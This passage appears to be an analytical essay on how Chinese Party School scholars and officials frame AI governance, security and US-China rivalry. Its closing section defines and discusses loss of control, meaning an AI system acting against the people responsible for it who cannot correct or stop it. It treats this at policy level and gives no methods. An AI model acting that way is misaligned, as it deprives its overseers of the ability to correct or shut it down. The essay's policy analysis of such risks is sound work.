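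Other analysts of the session also saw a large role for AI. The European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* describes the session as part of a shift in which Chinese leaders embraced AI "in full", despite earlier hesitation. CSET's introduction to its translation draws a narrower conclusion, that the Party still worries about controlling online discussion and that Xi appears to see AI as more of a help than a threat to that control.

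Even this rests on one sentence, in which Xi mentions the challenges first. The wording favors CSET's reading because 支持条件 means conditions that support the work of governing the internet. CSIS's *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo* loses that sense by translating the phrase as "opportunities". CSET's reading is the best of the three because it makes the weakest claim. The readout does not mention algorithms, so it can't confirm Zhao's proposal about them, although both he and Xi use the stock terms "positive energy" and core socialist values.

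### AI among the dangers to national security

At the Central Party School, Tang sets out a theory of security but does not apply it to AI, and He Zhe writes about AI mostly in terms of social order. Writers at other institutions have connected AI and security more directly.

Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, both of China University of Mining and Technology, come closest to Tang in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* ("How AI affects political security, and how to govern the risks"). They say that AI can support political security by helping the state identify needs, make decisions and monitor results. They also warn that it could increase conflict between states over control of cyberspace, draw some users away from the official ideology, and weaken public attachment to the political system. One cause of these dangers is that recommendation algorithms bypass the editors who used to decide what people saw. Zhang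 and Xu want stronger human checks alongside automated ones, much as Li did for generated text.

A wider list comes from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. In December 2024 the head of an office at its centre for research on the holistic concept published an essay on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarised the dangers it covers:

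- attacks that trick AI systems into making errors
- systems whose decisions nobody can explain
- deepfakes
- AI-assisted cyberattacks
- disruption of society
- slower progress in AI than other countries

The last of these would be unusual on most Western lists of AI risks. It follows from a doctrine that treats technological weakness as a security problem, so security concerns can justify speeding up AI development as well as slowing it down. The essay still rejects "development first, governance later" and recommends work on making AI explainable and on preventing its use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

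In February 2025, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued that national security agendas must include existential risk from AI and warned against putting systems nobody can explain into nuclear command, according to AI Safety in China.

The leadership has mostly kept these physical dangers separate from ideology. At a Politburo session on 28 February 2025, Xi placed AI safety under public security, alongside disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity, according to Concordia AI. The Central Committee's July 2024 decision made the same division, placing AI safety oversight among large-scale threats to the public and covering AI-generated content in another section. The articles by Li and Zhao are about content, so they are poor evidence of how seriously officials take accidents or weapons.

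### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Analysts disagree about whether officials who use this phrase mean state control or human control of AI. Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that *anquan*, the first word of the phrase, can mean either safety or security. Sheehan found that senior leaders had used the phrase for years in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI, not to technical safety.

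He also thought official concerns were widening. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the call in October 2023. After the July 2024 decision, an article in People's Daily called for technology to ensure the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", where "controllability" plainly refers to the models themselves.

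Sun Litao's call for "controllable" university computing still uses the older meaning. Zhang Donggang means something different again when he demands that AI develop "securely and under control". He wants to keep scholarship directed at its political goal.

In its newsletter AI Safety in China, Concordia AI interpreted an essay by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, as showing concern about loss of control. The essay, which used the stock phrase, appeared in Qiushi on 15 April 2025, eleven years to the day after Xi introduced the holistic concept. It has no connection with the Central Party School or Study Times. Chen's rank gives it far more weight than an article by Zhao or Tang, but his ministry works on intelligence, counter-intelligence and political security, and only one paragraph of the long essay deals with technology.

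In that paragraph Chen describes the growth of AI as "explosive" and accuses advanced countries of maliciously holding back those trying to catch up. He says AI could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and the way states govern society, and he asks for better risk assessment to keep technology safe, reliable and controllable. Concordia AI bases its inference on that last phrase. But the complaint about foreign obstruction fits Sheehan's sovereign reading at least as well, and a month earlier the same newsletter had noted that the CICIR essay used the phrase without explicitly addressing loss of control. Xi's 2023 initiative had already called for AI to remain under human control, so Chen had clearer wording available if he meant that people might lose control of AI.

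## Party School scholars on AI ethics, global rules and rivalry with the United States

Xi Jinping used that clearer wording on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there according to Concordia AI. He said AI must always remain under human control, and that countries should together oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and any country putting its own security above that of others. People's Daily (2026) printed the speech the next day, and on 29 July the Party committee of Jishou University studied it as the first item on its agenda.

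Much of the speech was about growth and foreign relations. Xi encouraged open-source AI and warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries fall behind. He presented the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed a year earlier, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He repeated his April 2025 request for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response to address risk. Near the end, he added that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control.

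Two Central Party School scholars, Wang Yukai and Li Shenglong, published on these questions before Xi's speech, so any overlap with it must come from earlier official texts or from ideas already common among Chinese specialists.

### Wang Yukai on the problems all countries share

Wang Yukai (2026) argues in *全球AI治理面临的共同议题及应对策略* ("Common issues and response strategies in global AI governance") that AI has greatly increased productivity and created problems that every country now faces. The paper appeared in that year's second issue of the Tianjin Party school's journal.

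Wang's byline lists the Central Party School first, followed by the third and fourth National Informatization Expert Advisory Committees, which advise on the use of information technology across government and the economy, and the academic committee of the China Society of Administrative Reform. The paper came out of a key project of the National Social Science Fund on how China should lead and manage the internet. Wang has therefore probably had more contact with policymakers than most professors, but his positions don't make the paper an official statement. The paper's venue isn't fully independent of his employer either, because the central school guides the Tianjin school's research.

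In his abstract Wang lists six problems:

- governance that lags behind the technology
- algorithmic "black boxes", whose workings people cannot see
- incomplete laws
- poor coordination among the parties involved
- fierce competition over international rules
- a widening digital divide

He traces these problems to AI's rapid change and global spread. Rapid change is a good explanation for why laws lag behind the technology, but a weaker one for black boxes, which result from how neural networks work and would exist even if progress stopped. Competition over rules has more to do with states' interests than with the pace of technology.

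The black boxes and the digital divide are the most specific items, since changes in either could be measured. Officials could complain about slow governance, incomplete laws and poor coordination with almost any new technology. Wang lists competition over international rules as a problem that countries share, whereas Xi, in Shanghai, blamed it on unnamed countries that stretch the concept of national security.

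Wang's responses are closer to official phrasing. He says China balances development with security, improves "top-level design" (central planning), refines rules and standards, deepens technical coordination and helps others build their capacity. The aim is a fair, open, inclusive and secure system of global governance. His abstract presents these as things China is already doing. It names no new law, agency or treaty, and it does not match each response to the problem it is meant to solve. Central planning, for example, has no obvious link to making neural networks easier to explain.

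Xi began his speech with four questions, three of which largely overlap with Wang's list: how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the divide keeps growing. The other question, how people should live with machines once machines begin to think, has no counterpart on Wang's list.

### What "people-centred" AI rests on

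Li Shenglong is a professor in the school's economics department and a distinguished professor at Huaqiao University's School of Marxism. Li argues in *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* that AI should be people-centred and serve "intelligence for good". The essay appeared in the twelfth issue of 2025 of Hongqi Wengao, a theory journal from the publisher of Qiushi. It is explicitly a commentary on the April 2025 Politburo study session, and most of its sections quote Xi's remarks there.

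Li argues that AI can change every industry, unlike technologies confined to one. He concludes that the usual ways of governing technology are no longer adequate for AI, and says that laws and ethical rules often lag behind it. He mentions biased algorithms, leaks of personal data, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. He thinks the state should respond with a single framework of policy, law and ethics, which would get the most benefit from AI at the least risk. Because he defines benefit as the well-being of the people, he wants the state to direct AI towards the weak points in public welfare.

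Li bases human primacy on the Party's duty to improve people's lives. He doesn't appeal to human dignity, or to anything else that people have and machines lack. He does not cite Marx either, despite his second post. By contrast, *“以人为本”推动“智能向善”治理逻辑的文明叙事* ("A civilisational narrative of how putting people first promotes AI for good"), an article in a South China Normal University journal, draws on historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way people produce what they need shapes their society. It starts from the needs of "real, historical people" and describes AI as a technology that both enables and replaces. This leads naturally to questions about work and who gains when machines take it over, which Li, an economist, hardly discusses.

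AI can be people-centred because people benefit from it or because people stay in charge of it. Li's argument from welfare supports the first sense much better than the second. A system that allocated hospital beds better than any official might serve patients well even if no human understood or reviewed its choices. Xi used both senses in Shanghai, putting people first in the general principle and asking separately for human control in his point on safety.

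Li is more specific about duties. He wants companies and research institutes to set up independent ethics bodies and disclose ethical problems that arise during research and development. He says companies should also ensure their products comply with legal and ethical norms, under the government's "unified guidance". He wants the state to pass specialised AI laws that specify how transparent and explainable systems must be and who is liable for harm. He also asks it to tighten supervision of data, write standards for each sector, set up platforms for AI safety regulation and publish regular guidance on new risks.

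Many Chinese writers ask for something similar. An essay translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, proposes ethics reviews at every stage from research to use, with firms bearing the main responsibility. Li goes a little further by demanding that developers disclose problems themselves, but he sets no penalty for those who don't and doesn't say what should happen when a review finds a system unsafe. He also writes mainly about the state as a regulator of AI, though it is also a major user. Members of the public may join discussions and submit comments, but he offers them no way to appeal against a department that uses AI badly.

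Most of this stays within the line that Xi set in April 2025. Li mostly adds practical detail, such as the disclosure rule and a call for better tools for value alignment (making an AI system act in accordance with human values) and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). He also wrote of "endogenous" risks, which arise inside the technology, and "derived" risks, which follow from it, a year before Xi used the same terms in Shanghai. Both terms are common in Chinese writing on technology risk, so the overlap is not evidence that Xi's speechwriters had read Li.

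Li does not say which values AI should be aligned with. In Shanghai, Xi said that the "common values of all humanity" should shape the values of AI, and that AI should not erode the distinctiveness of national cultures. Zhao Weidong had asked for core socialist values in algorithms used in China. The two demands are compatible if the common values are few and each country adds its own, but a developer who wanted to sell one model in many countries would need to know which values are common and which are national.

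### Self-reliance, export controls and cooperation

The Central Party School has specialists on foreign strategy. An older biography on ThinkIN China lists Liang Yabin as an associate professor in the school's Institute for International Strategic Studies, with a doctorate from Peking University and a year at Cornell. Li Shenglong is the better source for an argument about AI and rivalry. He doesn't name the United States but plainly has it in mind when he writes about blockades and reliance on foreign technology.

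Li says major countries are issuing AI policies to try to dominate a new round of technological competition. He wants special funds and incentives for research on high-end chips and basic software, so that China depends less on foreign suppliers. He also wants tighter control over data, as part of what he calls digital sovereignty. He sees governance as a means of competing, because predictable rules give companies the confidence to invest, and a country that helps write international standards gains influence over everyone who uses them.

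He then says China should help write global rules, share its experience through the Belt and Road digital network, and strengthen exchanges with the world's leading AI companies and research institutions. He hopes this cooperation will prevent "technological fragmentation and blockades".

These aims are compatible if they apply to different things. A country can make its own chips, so that no foreign government can cut off the supply, while its scientists publish openly and its diplomats negotiate standards. China may bargain better once it depends less on others. But many of the leading companies Li wants to learn from are American, and US export controls limit what some of them may sell to China. Li's digital sovereignty could also restrict exchanges from the Chinese side, because joint AI research often requires sharing data. He does not say which aim should take priority when they conflict.

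According to Fudan University, the US trade representative said chip controls were not a major topic of the Beijing summit in May 2026. Donald Trump said China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own". Trump had an interest in presenting this as China's choice. But if he was right, Beijing was declining chips it could have bought, and self-reliance had become more than a defence against export controls.

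At the same summit the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection of essays from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. Sun Chenghao of CISS recalls that the two governments held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that Xi and Joe Biden agreed that November that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found Chinese experts cautiously optimistic about the new agreement. In October, after Xi and Trump had met again, it was still asking what would come next.

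The essays' plans for cooperation are far more detailed than Wang's or Li's. Qi Haotian, of Peking University, proposes a channel for checking whether a dangerous anomaly linked to AI is real, local, disguised or still spreading. Each side would quickly send a short set of facts, including when the incident happened, which sectors it affected and what had been done to contain it. The channel would not be used to settle blame during a crisis. Dong Ting of CISS suggests a similar arrangement for fake videos and other urgent false information, so that both governments would have a few hours to check before they react.

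The difference partly reflects the writers' roles. CISS has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, so its writers know what their American counterparts might accept. Li was explaining a Politburo session to Party readers and had little reason to propose a hotline.

### The objection to stretching national security

Xi's complaint in Shanghai is in some tension with his own very broad doctrine, the holistic national security concept. Li says AI governance "must persist in" this outlook, and later in the same essay objects to blockades. A China News Service commentary, reposted by a website run by the Party's Propaganda Department, quotes the complaint approvingly and does not mention the doctrine.

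An American official could fairly ask why China may treat films, textbooks and recommendation algorithms as security matters if the United States may not do the same with advanced chips.

The best reply is that the complaint concerns what a country does to others. In a single sentence, Xi linked stretching national security with putting one's own security above everyone else's. On this reading, a government may protect as many fields as it likes at home, as long as it doesn't use security to justify holding back another country's development. The holistic concept covers what China should protect, while US export controls, in the Chinese view, stop other countries from buying what they need to grow.

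This removes the contradiction in principle but works less well in practice, because broad security policies at home also affect foreigners. Rules on content and data determine which foreign AI services can operate in China. China also has its own export controls. In October 2026 Concordia AI analysed new Chinese controls on AI and thought they would not end the release of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). Washington can use the same defence as Beijing, arguing that its chip controls protect the United States from military uses of AI and that any harm to Chinese growth is a side effect.

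Both governments would need a test of proportion to tell a legitimate measure from a stretched one, such as how serious the danger is and whether a narrower restriction would deal with it. Xi did not offer one, and neither does Li. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, argues that treating technology too much as a security matter deepens distrust and makes cooperation on safety politically impossible just when countries need it most. Her argument would apply to any government, but she asks Washington to change its thinking.

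### Loss of control

Specialists usually use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, who cannot correct or stop it. A black box is a different problem, since people can switch off a system they don't understand. A black box makes loss of control harder to notice, but Wang doesn't draw that connection in his abstract or include loss of control among his six problems.

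Of these scholars, only Li clearly raises the danger of losing control of AI. He writes that there are "even risks of technology spinning out of control and backfiring on humanity". This is a single clause in a long essay, and he moves straight on to general remedies such as laws, ethics and public supervision. He doesn't explain how a system might escape control, which abilities would make this likely, or who should be able to shut it down. He recommends alignment and red-teaming tools, which are relevant, but as protection against AI risks in general. His colleague He Zhe, who worried about talking robot dogs, was also thinking more of social order than of systems that resist correction.

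Xi gave loss of control more prominence in Shanghai, where he called for measures against it and for human control. He did not define the term, so he may also have meant a technology that spreads faster than governments can regulate it. His question about machines that begin to think suggests that he was at least partly referring to control over the systems themselves.

People outside the school had been more explicit about loss of control before he spoke. In March 2026 Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, told a forum in Beijing that AI must never develop abilities that escape human control. Sun Chenghao listed AI agents slipping out of control as a danger separate from biological risks and terrorism. By September China's AI regulator had also flagged the risk, according to Concordia AI.

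Agreement on the principle still leaves open what counts as control. Qi Haotian points out that AI can enter military decisions at many stages, so leaving the final decision to a human settles very little. Commanders may formally decide everything while AI selects what they see, recommends what they do and leaves them only seconds to object. Neither Xi's formula nor the duties Li sets out for developers and the state make clear whether that would count as human control.
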